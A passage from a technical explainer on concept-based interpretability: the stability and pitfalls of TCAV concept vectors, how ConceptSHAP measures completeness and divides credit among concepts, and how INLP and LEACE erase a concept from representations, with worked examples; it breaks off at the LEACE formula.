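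Wenkmann and Garreau, on the other hand, find that vectors from different methods come out very similar. The strength of the penalty on large weights may explain part of the disagreement. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, work this out for ridge regression, a linear classifier with such a penalty, whose weights are

$$w = \left(\tfrac{1}{n} X X^{\top} + \lambda I\right)^{-1} \frac{X y}{\sqrt{n}},$$

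where the columns of $X$ are the $n$ representations and $y$ holds labels of $+1$ and $-1$. The first term in the brackets contains the correlations between coordinates. When the penalty $\lambda$ is large, the second term swamps it, and with equally large sets the weights become proportional to the difference of means. So two users can both report "classifier weights" and have vectors of quite different kinds. Similarity between methods also doesn't show that any of them matches the true direction.

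The difference of means, however, picks up concepts correlated with the one being measured. In the earlier example, $h = (F, S)$ and food and service agree in 80% of reviews. Service averages 0.6 in the reviews with good food and $-0.6$ in the others, so the difference of means is $(2, 1.2)$. Moving $h$ by this vector changes the service-only rating by 1.2 stars, the same false effect that the plain comparison of averages gave. The two calculations always agree when the head is linear. A support vector machine that finds the widest gap gives $(1, 0)$, because some reviews have good food with bad service or the reverse. Moving $h$ along that vector correctly leaves the service-only rating unchanged. The case for the difference of means therefore assumes that everything else in $h$ is unrelated to the concept, and Pahde and colleagues leave correlated concepts to future research.

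A user can detect a tilted vector with a few counterfactual pairs by running both versions of each input through $\phi$, averaging the changes in $h$, and computing the cosine similarity between this average and the CAV. Without pairs, a user can still fit both kinds of vector and check whether the TCAV score changes. If it does, at least one of the vectors represents the concept inaccurately.

### How many random examples are enough?

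Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run may become 0.5 in the next when the random examples are redrawn. The difference of means shows how this variation depends on the number of random examples, $N$. If the concept examples stay the same, $d$ varies only through an average over $N$ random representations, whose variance falls as $1/N$.

For logistic regression with a penalty, Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the same rate holds as $N$ grows and the concept set stays fixed. If $\beta_N$ is the fitted vector and $\beta_\infty$ its limit,

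$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma_\beta),$$

so the error is approximately normal and its variance shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The theorem assumes that a limit exists, and gives the speed at which the vector approaches it. It also requires the random examples to lie on all sides of the concept average. The paper has similar results for support vector machines and the difference of means.

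To test the rate, they trained 50 vectors at each of several values of $N$ between 10 and 300, and repeated this ten times. The networks included image classifiers, a small income predictor, two text models and two models that combine images and text. The variance fell roughly as $1/N$ in all the networks. The choice of layer and the training settings mostly changed the amount of variance at a given $N$.

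A large $N$ removes only the variation that comes from the random set. Schnoor and Tiomoko also treat the concept examples as a random draw, and the covariance of the difference of means is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(d) = \frac{\Sigma_-}{N} + \frac{\Sigma_+}{n_+},$$

where $n_+$ is the number of concept examples and $\Sigma_-$ and $\Sigma_+$ are the covariances of the two sets. Suppose the coordinates' variances add up to 1 in each set and there are 50 concept examples. Going from 50 to 500 random examples reduces the total variance of $d$ from 0.04 to 0.022, and no number of them can bring it below 0.02. Many concept sets are about that small: Wenkmann and Garreau put the average in Broden, a widely used collection, at 50 examples.

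In most of their settings, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling as $N$ grew, even though the vector kept getting more stable. They attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity is at or near zero, where a tiny change in the vector flips the sign. If a fifth of the zebra photographs are like this and flip together, the score changes by 0.2. When the sensitivity is tiny but nonzero, its sign would eventually settle, but perhaps only at an impractically large $N$. Averaging the score over $s$ independent runs divides its variance by $s$.

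Based on these two results, they recommend using the difference of means with as many random examples as possible when a stable vector is needed, for instance to correct a network's bias. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend splitting the same pool of random examples into several runs of modest size and averaging the scores. To show how much a result varies, they recommend reporting the spread of scores over new random sets, and then resampling the concept examples too.

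### What counts as "not the concept"

A TCAV score can also shift with the choice of non-concept examples, as Schnoor and colleagues point out. Nicolson and colleagues encountered this with a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. They trained CAVs for the signs that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks, with 70 images per concept. When the non-concept examples were random images, the classifiers were only 50 to 65% accurate, in some cases no better than guessing. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75% when they instead used images that experts had marked as lacking the sign.

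The new vectors for concepts with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, were often more similar to each other than to any other vector. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negative set causes this, and a small example shows how it could. Suppose the two concepts have average representations $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and the negative examples average $(0, -3)$. The differences of means are then $(1, 3)$ and $(-1, 3)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Both vectors mainly encode the presence of vascular structures, and only weakly encode whether they are regular.

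With either negative set, many of the TCAV scores agreed across layers, and the irregular signs had high scores for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that neither set of vectors can give meaningful scores for these concepts. Plausible scores like these tend to stop people from checking the vectors. A researcher can check them by measuring the classifier's accuracy on new images and by fitting the vectors again with different negative examples. If the second fit greatly changes the cosine similarities between concepts, the label on the vector is unreliable.

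### The same concept in different layers

A user has to choose a layer, and the answer may depend on the choice. Nicolson and colleagues call the vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ from two layers consistent if moving along either has the same effect on every input:

$$f_{12}(h_1 + v_1) = h_2 + v_2,$$

where $f_{12}$ is the part of the network between the layers. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero along the way, which is enough to rule this out. Take a single coordinate and $v_1 = 1$. An input at 1 moves to 2, and the later layer moves by 1 as well. An input at $-2$ moves to $-1$, and the later layer stays at 0. No single $v_2$ fits both. Nicolson and colleagues prove that exact consistency is possible only if $f_{12}$ is a linear function plus a periodic one that repeats at intervals of exactly $v_1$.

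Hardly any real network could meet such a strict condition, so how often scores from different layers contradict each other matters more. For each concept and class, they took the share $p$ of layers in which the TCAV score was above the random baseline and computed $|2(p - 0.5)|$, which is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they are evenly split. The mean was 0.841 on their Elements shapes and 0.868 for ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs, so on average about 92 to 93% of the layers were on the same side of the baseline. But in 23% of the cases for Elements and 14% for ResNet-50, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

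For example, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the probes were more than 93% accurate in both. The causal concept effect has only one value for a given change, so at least one of the two scores has the wrong sign. Wenkmann and Garreau's later results suggest that more random examples would not help, because the vector in each layer converges to its own limit. Researchers can check for this by computing the score in several layers and reporting all the results, including those that disagree.

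### Entangled vectors

In the earlier Elements experiment, only triangles could be red. In a more extreme version, red and triangles always occurred together, and the CAVs for the two concepts were almost as similar as repeated fits of the same concept. The CAVs for colours that exclude each other often had negative cosine similarities, so the "red" vector also meant "not blue" and "not green". Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing the similarity between every pair of concept vectors and comparing the results with what one knows about the concepts. For example, "regular" and "irregular" should not have similar vectors.

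This check is less clear-cut when the vectors are classifier weights. Suppose the noise is the same as in Haufe and Meinecke's example, and one concept moves $h$ along $(1, 0)$ while another moves it along $(0, 1)$. These directions are at right angles, but the best directions for reading the concepts are proportional to $(0.15, 0.30)$ and $(0.30, 1.02)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. A high similarity is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that the network mixes the two concepts. Comparing the differences of means as well helps show whether it does, if the concepts don't share a negative set.

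### Where the concept is in the picture

In a convolutional network, a CAV has a separate set of entries for each position in the layer's grid. If the stripes in the concept examples are always on the left, the entries on the right can be close to zero, so the head's response to stripes there hardly affects the derivative. The vector then represents "stripes on the left", even if it is labelled "stripes". Nicolson and colleagues used this deliberately to make CAVs for particular positions. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while the scores of those for the right were often no different from those of random vectors.

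Nicolson and colleagues check whether a CAV depends on position by folding it back into its grid and mapping the length of the vector at each position. The map should be roughly even for a concept that can appear anywhere. In the melanoma network, the map for dark image borders was strong only along the top. Training with randomly flipped images made the classifier more accurate, but the map remained uneven, so the examples were probably not the only cause of the unevenness. Nicolson and colleagues also report preliminary evidence of position-dependent vectors in transformers. This map is not available for transformers, but a user can train separate vectors on examples with the concept in different places and compare their scores.

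## How does ConceptSHAP divide credit among concepts?

TCAV tests one concept at a time, so a user can find ten concepts with high scores and still not know whether they account for most of what a classifier does. ConceptSHAP measures how much of the classifier's accuracy a whole set of concepts can reproduce, then divides that total among the concepts. *On Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. The published version, *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), kept the rule for dividing the total but measured the total differently.

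### Concept scores and completeness

The method splits an input into parts, such as patches of an image or runs of ten words, and takes one representation $h$ for each part. Both $h$ and the concept directions $v_1, \dots, v_m$ have length 1, so the inner product $h \cdot v_j$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. The concept score keeps this number only if it reaches a threshold $\beta$:

$$z_j = \begin{cases} h \cdot v_j & \text{if } h \cdot v_j \ge \beta, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

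Yeh and colleagues argue that an inner product below the threshold means only that the part is not close to the concept. They scale each part's $m$ scores to length 1 and join the scores of all parts into one list. Suppose a part consists of ten words about a superb lobster and a pleasant waiter, and its inner products are 0.8 with "good food", 0.4 with "good service" and 0.1 with "noise". With a threshold of $\beta = 0.3$, the scores are $(0.8, 0.4, 0)$, or $(0.89, 0.45, 0)$ after scaling.

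The threshold also removes negative values. A complaint about the food might have an inner product of $-0.8$ with "good food", so it scores 0, the same as a remark about the car park. If the classifier treats the complaint and the remark differently, the concept set needs a separate direction for bad food.

The next step feeds the scores back into the network. The head $g$ takes a representation, not a list of scores, so Yeh and colleagues train a small network $r$, with 500 hidden units, to turn the scores into a representation. (They call this map $g$ and the head $h$.) The completeness score of a set $S$ of concepts is

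$$\eta(S) = \frac{\max_r \Pr\left[y = \arg\max_k g_k(r(z_S(x)))\right] - a_0}{\Pr\left[y = \arg\max_k g_k(\phi(x))\right] - a_0}.$$

Here $z_S(x)$ is the list of scores for the concepts in $S$, $y$ is the correct class, $\arg\max_k$ picks the class with the highest output, and $a_0$ is the accuracy of random guessing. For example, if the classifier is 90% accurate, random guessing is 50% accurate, and the head is 82% accurate using only the concept scores, the completeness is $(0.82 - 0.5)/(0.9 - 0.5) = 0.8$.

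The completeness formula measures how often the reconstruction gives the correct answer, not how often it agrees with the model. Suppose there are two classes, and the classifier and the reconstruction are each right on 90% of inputs. Completeness is then 1, but if their errors fall on different inputs, the two disagree on 20% of them. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using the model's own prediction as $y$, which seems better when the aim is to explain the model.

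### The Shapley value

A concept's contribution to the total depends on which concepts are already in the set. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages over all the possibilities. Imagine adding the $m$ concepts one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much completeness rises when concept $i$ joins. The average rise is its ConceptSHAP value:

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m - |S| - 1)!}{m!}\left[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\right],$$

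where $C$ is the full set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the concepts in $S$ come before $i$.

Shapley values are the only division that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the completeness of the full set.
- Symmetry: two concepts that always add the same amount, whatever else is in the set, receive the same value.
- Dummy: a concept that never adds anything receives zero.
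- Additivity: if a total is the sum of two measures, each concept's value is the sum of its values under the two.

Additivity lets Yeh and colleagues break the result down by class. They compute completeness separately on each class's inputs. The average of the resulting values, weighted by class size, equals the overall value.

The axioms specify how to divide a total fairly, whatever the total measures. A dummy, for example, is a concept that adds no recoverable accuracy, which is different from a concept that the head does not respond to. SHAP, the better-known method that assigns Shapley values to input features, has a similar problem. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models in which the relevant feature gets a SHAP score of 0 and the remaining features get nonzero scores. Those examples concern features rather than concepts, but ConceptSHAP relies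 on the same axioms, which do not guarantee that a score measures what the user wants to know.

### Two concepts that overlap, and two that need each other

Suppose the classifier with 90% accuracy sorts restaurant reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and the two concepts are praise for the food and praise for the chef. Either one lets the head reach 82%, and both together let it reach 86%, so the completeness scores are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. A concept adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second:

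$$s_1 = s_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 - 0.8) = 0.45.$$

If the user had left out the chef concept, the food concept would have received 0.8. A modest ConceptSHAP value can therefore mean that a concept matters little or that another concept in the set carries much the same information. Reporting the completeness of each concept by itself, along with its ConceptSHAP value, would distinguish the two cases.

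The values also depend on which directions the user chooses. Suppose $h = (F, S)$, where food and service are unrelated, and the classifier uses only service and is always right. If we ignore the threshold, the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ receive values of 0 and 1. The mixed directions $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$ together contain the same information, so their joint completeness is also 1. Each alone gives the right answer in 75% of cases, a completeness of 0.5, so each receives a value of 0.5. A high total therefore doesn't show whether each direction matches its label.

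The example that Yeh and colleagues use to motivate completeness is an XOR, a function that is 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. With two inputs, this could be a classifier that flags mixed reviews, those with good food and bad service or the reverse. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be 1 for good and 0 for bad, independently and equally often. The output is then

$$f = c_1 + c_2 - 2c_1c_2.$$

If we know only that the food was good, the chance of a mixed review is still 50%, so each concept alone has a completeness of 0. The two concepts together have a completeness of 1, and each receives $\frac{1}{2}(0) + \frac{1}{2}(1) = 0.5$.

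Unlike ConceptSHAP, TCAV does not detect that the output depends on the two concepts. The derivative of $f$ along $c_1$ is $1 - 2c_2$, which is $+1$ when the service is bad and $-1$ when it is good. Each case makes up half of the mixed reviews, so the TCAV score is 0.5, which its significance test treats as no effect. (A trained network might not follow this formula between the four combinations, so its derivatives could differ.) The average causal concept effect is also zero, because better food raises the output by 1 in half the reviews and lowers it by 1 in the others.

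A reviewer for NeurIPS 2020, which published the paper, called this example pathological because a subset of concepts usually gives partial information. That is fair for a pure XOR, but milder interactions are common. For example, a rude waiter can easily matter more when the food is bad. The drawback of ConceptSHAP's generality is that a value of 0.5 doesn't show whether the concept raises or lowers an output, and in their first version Yeh and colleagues used TCAV to find out which class each concept supported.

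### Finding the directions

ConceptSHAP accepts any set of directions, including CAVs trained on labelled examples. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (2023) computes completeness for predefined concepts on photographs of birds and other animals. The CEBaB comparison uses an altered ConceptSHAP with labelled concepts such as food and service. But Yeh and colleagues mostly let an algorithm find the directions, and people name them afterwards.

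The algorithm keeps the network fixed and adjusts the directions and the map $r$ together by gradient descent. It maximises the log-probability that the head gives to the correct class, plus two terms that should make the concepts easier to interpret. One term rewards each direction for being close to its nearest patches or phrases in the training data. The other penalises directions that are similar to one another. To interpret a direction, a person looks at its nearest patches and decides what they have in common.

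The first test used synthetic images containing up to 15 shapes, such as crosses and stars, in random colours and places. Each image had 15 yes-or-no labels, which depended on only five of the shapes. Some labels were XORs of two shapes. A network trained on 48,000 images got 99.9% of the labels right. For each discovered direction, graduate students looked at the ten nearest patches and chose the shape the patches had in common. All eight students who tested the new algorithm identified all five relevant shapes. Students identified an average of 3.9 using directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, and 3.0 using ACE, an earlier method that clusters image segments and ranks them by TCAV score.

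This is strong evidence that the algorithm can find the right directions in clean data, but it does not test how ConceptSHAP divides credit. The researchers knew the rule behind every label and could have calculated how much accuracy each shape should contribute, but they did not compare the ConceptSHAP values with those amounts.

The next test used photographs of 50 kinds of animals and a network with 90% accuracy. The algorithm found 70 concepts, and the researchers kept 53 after dropping near-duplicates. One concept, whose nearest image patches showed grass, had a high ConceptSHAP value for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Yeh and colleagues explain that all three animals appear in grassland. Grass is therefore useful for guessing the animal, but only editing it out of a photograph could show whether the network's answer changes.

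Ten people also judged whether the concepts made sense. For each concept, they saw four patches and chose which of three others belonged with them. They chose correctly 73.3% of the time for the new method, 60% for k-means clustering and 26.7% for PCA, where guessing would give 33.3%. With three concepts per method, that is 22, 18 and 8 correct answers out of 30, so the new method beat clustering by only four answers.

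### The largest value and the largest shift

The text experiment comes closest to a causal check. Yeh and colleagues trained a network to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, with 90% accuracy, and found four concepts with a joint completeness of 0.97. If guessing is right half the time, the scores for these four concepts are enough to reach about 88.8% accuracy. They then took five short phrases from the 500 nearest to a concept, appended them to every test review, and recorded the network's average output, which is higher when predictions are more positive. Without the added phrases, the average was 0.516.

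| Concept | Frequent words in its nearest phrases | ConceptSHAP | Average output after appending | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 | $-0.413$ |
| 2 | not, too, even | 0.306 | 0.364 | $-0.152$ |
| 3 | movies, like, love | 0.174 | 0.594 | $+0.078$ |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 | $+0.162$ |

Concept 2 has the highest ConceptSHAP value, but the phrases of concept 1 move the output almost three times as far. Concept 4 has the lowest value and the second-largest shift. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 may detect weakly negative reviews that concept 1 misses, and so add more to completeness. This is plausible, but they did not test it. A concept's ConceptSHAP value depends on how many reviews it helps to classify, not on how far it moves the output on each one. The low value of concept 4 may have a similar explanation. With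 only two classes, scores that identify the negative reviews also identify the positive ones by elimination, so detecting strong praise adds little.

The shifts are not exact causal concept effects either. Appending praise to a hostile review makes the review contradict itself, whereas a counterfactual pair would replace the complaint with praise. The phrases also differ in more than the concept. One for concept 1, "wasting my time with a comment but this movie", also mentions time and commenting. After a NeurIPS reviewer asked for a control, the researchers also appended five random sentences. The average output fell only to 0.498, so adding text explains little of the larger shifts by itself.

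### Too many subsets, and a sum that does not match

The exact formula needs the completeness of every subset of concepts, and $m$ concepts have $2^m$ subsets. That is 16 subsets for four concepts and about $9 \times 10^{15}$ for 53. The definition also uses the best map $r$ for each subset, so each subset needs its own training run. Reusing the map trained on the full set would take less compute, but that map may do badly on a subset even when a map trained on that subset's scores would do well.

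Yeh and colleagues used KernelSHAP, which replaces the full sum with a regression. It fits a linear model that predicts $\eta(S)$ by adding up one value for each concept in $S$. It weights the subsets so that fitting the model to all of them would give the exact Shapley values, while fitting it to a sample gives an estimate. Discovering the animal concepts and computing their values took about three hours on one graphics card. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) warns that approximations of Shapley values may slightly break some of their properties.

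Efficiency seems to be one of the properties that do not hold. The four IMDB values add up to 0.901, but the completeness of the set is 0.97. In the 2019 version, the values of five concepts for a different IMDB model add up to 1.21, but the completeness is 0.995. Rounding cannot explain either gap, and the researchers state in the appendix only that they computed the values by regression with KernelSHAP. The regression may not have forced the values to add up to the total, or completeness may have varied between training runs of $r$.

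The missing 0.069 is larger than the 0.026 difference between concepts 1 and 2, so the order of those two is uncertain. The contrast between concepts 2 and 4 is more reliable. Their shifts are about the same size, but one has more than twice the ConceptSHAP value of the other.

### Does completeness describe the model?

Yeh and colleagues send the concept scores through the model's own head instead of training a new classifier on them. They say that training $r$ alone takes less computation, and that completeness then takes the model's architecture and parameters into account. The second reason does not hold for the definition as written, because the definition allows any map $r$. The map can predict the class from the concept scores and output a representation that the head assigns to that class. The accuracy is then that of the best possible prediction from the scores, whatever the head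 does with ordinary inputs.

The theorem of Feng and colleagues makes this concrete for one concept and one prediction that each take the values $+1$ and $-1$. The accuracy that the best map can recover is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell = \pm 1} \Pr(c = \ell)\,\bigl|\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid c = \ell]\bigr|.$$

The formula depends only on how often each combination of concept and prediction occurs. If the concept and prediction agree on 80% of inputs, and the two values of each are equally common, both conditional averages have size 0.6 and the result is 0.8. Two networks with the same predictions therefore get the same result, even if only one of them uses the concept. Feng and colleagues describe completeness as measuring sufficiency, meaning how well the concept predicts the output.

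The limited size of a real $r$ restricts what it can do, but it receives more information than the number of concepts suggests. The list keeps each part's scores separate, so four concepts on a $7 \times 7$ grid of image patches give $r$ 196 numbers, which include where each concept occurs. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked how the results depend on the architecture of $r$, the layer and the threshold, and was satisfied with the researchers' answer.

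The map can give credit to something that the head does not use. For example, let $h = (S, D)$, where $D$ is a copy of the service quality $S$, and let the head compute the rating as $3 + S$, so that it does not use $D$. A user who tests the direction $(0, 1)$ gets scores that reveal $D$, and therefore $S$. The map copies this information into the first coordinate, the head gives the right answer every time, and the direction receives a completeness of 1. A concept that is only correlated with $S$ would get partial credit in the same way.

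The 2019 definition would have revealed this, because it used no learned map. It projected $h$ onto the space spanned by the concept directions, which sets everything outside that space to zero, and passed the result to the head. In the example, this leaves $(0, D)$, so the rating is 3 for every review and completeness is 0. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) also avoids a learned map, by measuring how much of a class's weight vector lies in the concepts' subspaces. With weights $(1, 0)$ and the direction $(0, 1)$, this measure is also 0. MCD's measure applies directly only when the head is a single linear layer, since a deeper head has no single weight vector for a class.

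Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, separate two errors that completeness tends to blur. The completeness error is the smallest difference from the model's outputs that any head could achieve from the concept scores. The fidelity error is the difference that remains when a decoder reconstructs $h$ from the scores and the model's own head does the rest. They prove that

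$$\text{completeness error} \le \text{fidelity error} \le L \times \text{reconstruction error},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the head's output can change as $h$ changes. A small completeness error therefore leaves open whether the model's own head would reach the same answer from the reconstructed representation. Testing fidelity is a real improvement, because a decoder that aims to reproduce $h$ cannot output an arbitrary representation for each class. It would still miss the copied coordinate, though, since the best reconstruction of $(S, D)$ from $D$ fills in $S$ correctly.

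The 2019 version exposed a weakness of projection by defining completeness in a second way. The second measure removes the concept directions from $h$, passes the remainder to the head, and calculates how much of the variation in the outputs disappears. On the synthetic shapes, a set of directions chosen to maximise this measure scored 1.0 on it and 0.0 on the projection measure. This can happen when the head multiplies coordinates. Suppose $h = (1, S)$ and the output is the product of the two coordinates. Every output becomes 0 if the first coordinate is removed, so all the variation disappears, but every output also becomes 0 if only that coordinate is kept, so none of the accuracy remains. The head needs the first coordinate for every prediction, even though it never changes and so carries no information about the review.

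## How does INLP remove a concept from a representation?

The 2019 version of ConceptSHAP removed concept directions from $h$, but a new probe may still find a concept in what remains. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) addresses this by removing one direction after another until linear probes fail. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduces INLP as a way to reduce bias, for example in hiring or loan decisions that should not depend on gender or race, and mentions interpretability only as a possible later use. The original purpose matters because a debiasing method can change the model, while an explanation has to describe the model as it is.

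INLP uses labelled data to learn which directions to remove, and it does not change the network's weights. Some earlier debiasing methods removed a direction that a person had picked, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", and missed whatever that person had not thought of. Others trained the network against a second network that learned to predict the protected attribute. This kind of training is hard to get right, and a new classifier could often still recover the attribute afterwards.

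### One projection by hand

Each round begins with a linear probe for the concept. If $w$ is its weight vector, scaled to length 1, INLP subtracts from every representation the part that lies along $w$:

$$Ph = h - (w \cdot h)\,w, \qquad P = I - ww^{\top}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and $ww^{\top}$ is the matrix that keeps only the part along $w$. With $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, the inner product is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, so

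$$Ph = (2, 1) - 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6).$$

The inner product of the result with $w$ is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$. It is zero for every input after projection, so the probe's score is always its constant $b$ and its prediction never changes. The vectors whose inner product with $w$ is zero form the nullspace of $w$, which gives the method its name. For a concept with several values, such as part of speech, the classifier has one weight vector per value, and a single round removes all of their directions from the representation.

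### Why one round is usually not enough

The projection disables one probe, but it doesn't stop a user from training another. Take the earlier reviews in which some diners gush whether or not the food is good, with $h = (F + E, E)$, where $F$ is food quality and $E$ is enthusiasm. The best weights for reading the food are $(0.71, -0.71)$. Once INLP has removed that direction, both coordinates equal $E + F/2$:

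| Food | Tone | Value of both coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| good | gushing | $1.5$ |
| good | dry | $-0.5$ |
| bad | gushing | $0.5$ |
| bad | dry | $-1.5$ |

If the four kinds of review are equally common, a new probe that predicts "good food" only for values above 1 is right 75% of the time. Better food moves $h$ along $(2, 0)$, which is not the direction the earlier probe used, so part of the movement remains after the projection.

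INLP therefore repeats the procedure:

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the concept from the current representations.
2. Project the representations onto the classifier's nullspace.
3. Go back to step 1, and stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

In the example, the second round finds the direction $(0.71, 0.71)$ and removes it. This makes the food unreadable, but it also leaves both coordinates at zero, so the enthusiasm is lost too. A real representation has hundreds of dimensions, so two rounds will not reduce it to zero, but each extra round can still remove information unrelated to the concept.

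### Why the product is a projection

After $n$ rounds, INLP returns one matrix, $P = P_n \cdots P_2 P_1$, which a user can apply to new inputs without knowing their labels. A projection is a linear map $Q$ that changes nothing when applied a second time, so $Q^2 = Q$, but the product of two projections is usually not a projection. For example, projecting $(1, 0)$ onto the horizontal axis leaves it unchanged, and then projecting it onto the diagonal line $y = x$ gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. Repeating both steps gives $(0.25, 0.25)$, and each further repetition halves the vector again.

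INLP avoids this because its directions are at right angles to one another. Suppose gradient descent starts the second classifier with weights of zero. Each training step adds a multiple of some training vector to the weights. All these vectors now lie in the nullspace of $w_1$, and so does any sum of their multiples, so $w_2 \cdot w_1 = 0$. The cross term in the product then disappears:

$$P_2P_1 = (I - w_2w_2^{\top})(I - w_1w_1^{\top}) = I - w_1w_1^{\top} - w_2w_2^{\top}.$$

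Applying $P_1$ and $P_2$ in either order gives the same result, so $(P_2P_1)(P_2P_1) = P_2^2P_1^2 = P_2P_1$. By the same argument, for a yes-or-no concept, $n$ rounds remove $n$ directions and project onto the vectors that all $n$ classifiers map to zero.

If the weights don't start at zero, they may keep a component along a direction that INLP has already removed, and the proof fails. Ravfogel and colleagues' code doesn't have this problem because it computes the projection onto the shared nullspace directly, which also avoids the rounding errors of a long matrix product.

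*Null It Out* also shows that one round changes the distance between two vectors by at most the difference between their components along $w$. If $w$ points towards "male", two words with equal components along it stay the same distance apart. The bound applies to a single round, and the changes can add up over many rounds.

### Word vectors and biographies

The first experiment used GloVe word vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues took the 7,500 words that lean most towards "he", the 7,500 that lean most towards "she" and 7,500 neutral ones, and ran 35 rounds of INLP. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. The initial 100% was expected because the labels came from a linear direction. After INLP, a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) addresses this weakness by adding a second, nonlinear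 stage to linear erasure.

Ten rounds of INLP reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%. Removing ten directions that people chose, such as "woman" minus "man", reduced it only to 80.7%. So the vectors carry gender in many directions that people would not think of.

After INLP, similarities between the word vectors agreed better with human judgements of how similar words are, and the correlation on SimLex-999, a standard test, rose from 0.373 to 0.489. This puzzled the researchers, because removing information should not normally help. They suggested that many words have a large gender component that is irrelevant to these judgements, but they did not test this.

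In the second main experiment, a classifier predicted people's occupations from 393,423 short biographies covering 28 professions. The fairness measure is the gap between the share of men and the share of women in a profession whom the classifier identifies correctly. The table gives the root mean square of this gap over all professions. BERT is a pretrained language model, and FastText is a set of word vectors.

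| Representation of the biography | Rounds of INLP | Accuracy before and after | Gap before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| word counts | 100 | 78.2%, 80.1% | 0.203, 0.124 |
| FastText | 150 | 78.1%, 73.0% | 0.184, 0.089 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9%, 75.2% | 0.184, 0.095 |

INLP roughly halved the gap with both FastText and BERT, and lowered accuracy by five to six points. In each round, the researchers trained the classifier on the biographies of a single, randomly chosen profession. A classifier may be unable to predict gender across the whole dataset but still able to predict it among nurses, so training on one profession at a time pushes INLP to remove gender within professions too.

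INLP lowered task accuracy much more when the attribute and the task were strongly correlated. In a test on tweets, Ravfogel and colleagues varied how often positive sentiment went with African American English. When sentiment and dialect were unrelated, INLP lowered sentiment accuracy only from 0.76 to 0.75. When 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones were in African American English, accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.67, while the gap shrank from 0.45 to 0.15. Some of the original accuracy may have come from using dialect to predict sentiment.

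In the fairness experiments, they retrained the last linear layer on the projected representations, which makes sense when the goal is a fairer classifier. To explain an existing classifier, one has to keep that layer unchanged, since a retrained layer may respond to different directions. Yanai Elazar and others later used INLP as an explanation method, erasing concepts to see how a model's behaviour changes.

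### When is a concept linearly gone?

INLP has no formula for the number of rounds. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gave an exact condition for linear guardedness, the state INLP aims at. A representation linearly guards a concept if, for any convex loss, no linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average loss of the predictions. Cross-entropy, which logistic regression minimises, is an example.

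For a concept label $z$ that is 1 or 0, they prove that this holds exactly when both classes have the same average representation, or equivalently when representation and concept have zero covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid z = 1] = \mathbb{E}[h \mid z = 0] \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Cov}(h, z) = 0.$$

The second form follows from the first because the covariance is the difference of the class means multiplied by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of inputs with $z = 1$.

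If the two classes have the same mean representation, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess. Replacing every representation with its class mean cannot raise a linear predictor's expected loss, because the loss is convex. When the means are equal, the predictor then receives the same vector for every input, so its output is constant. Conversely, if the means differ, moving the weights slightly towards their difference lowers the cross-entropy below that of the constant guess.

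To hide a yes-or-no concept from linear classifiers, a linear map only has to send one direction to zero, the difference between the class means. INLP needs many rounds because each round removes the direction of a classifier's weights, and those weights can point in a different direction.

The condition depends on averages that a user has to estimate from a sample. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee therefore holds on the data used to fit the eraser but not automatically on new data. A probe that fails on the fitting data shows only that the eraser was computed correctly, so a user has to test the result on separate examples.

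### LEACE and the smallest change

Many linear maps send the difference of means to zero, including the one that turns every vector into zero. Belrose and colleagues look for the map that changes the representations least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new. Their solution, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), is

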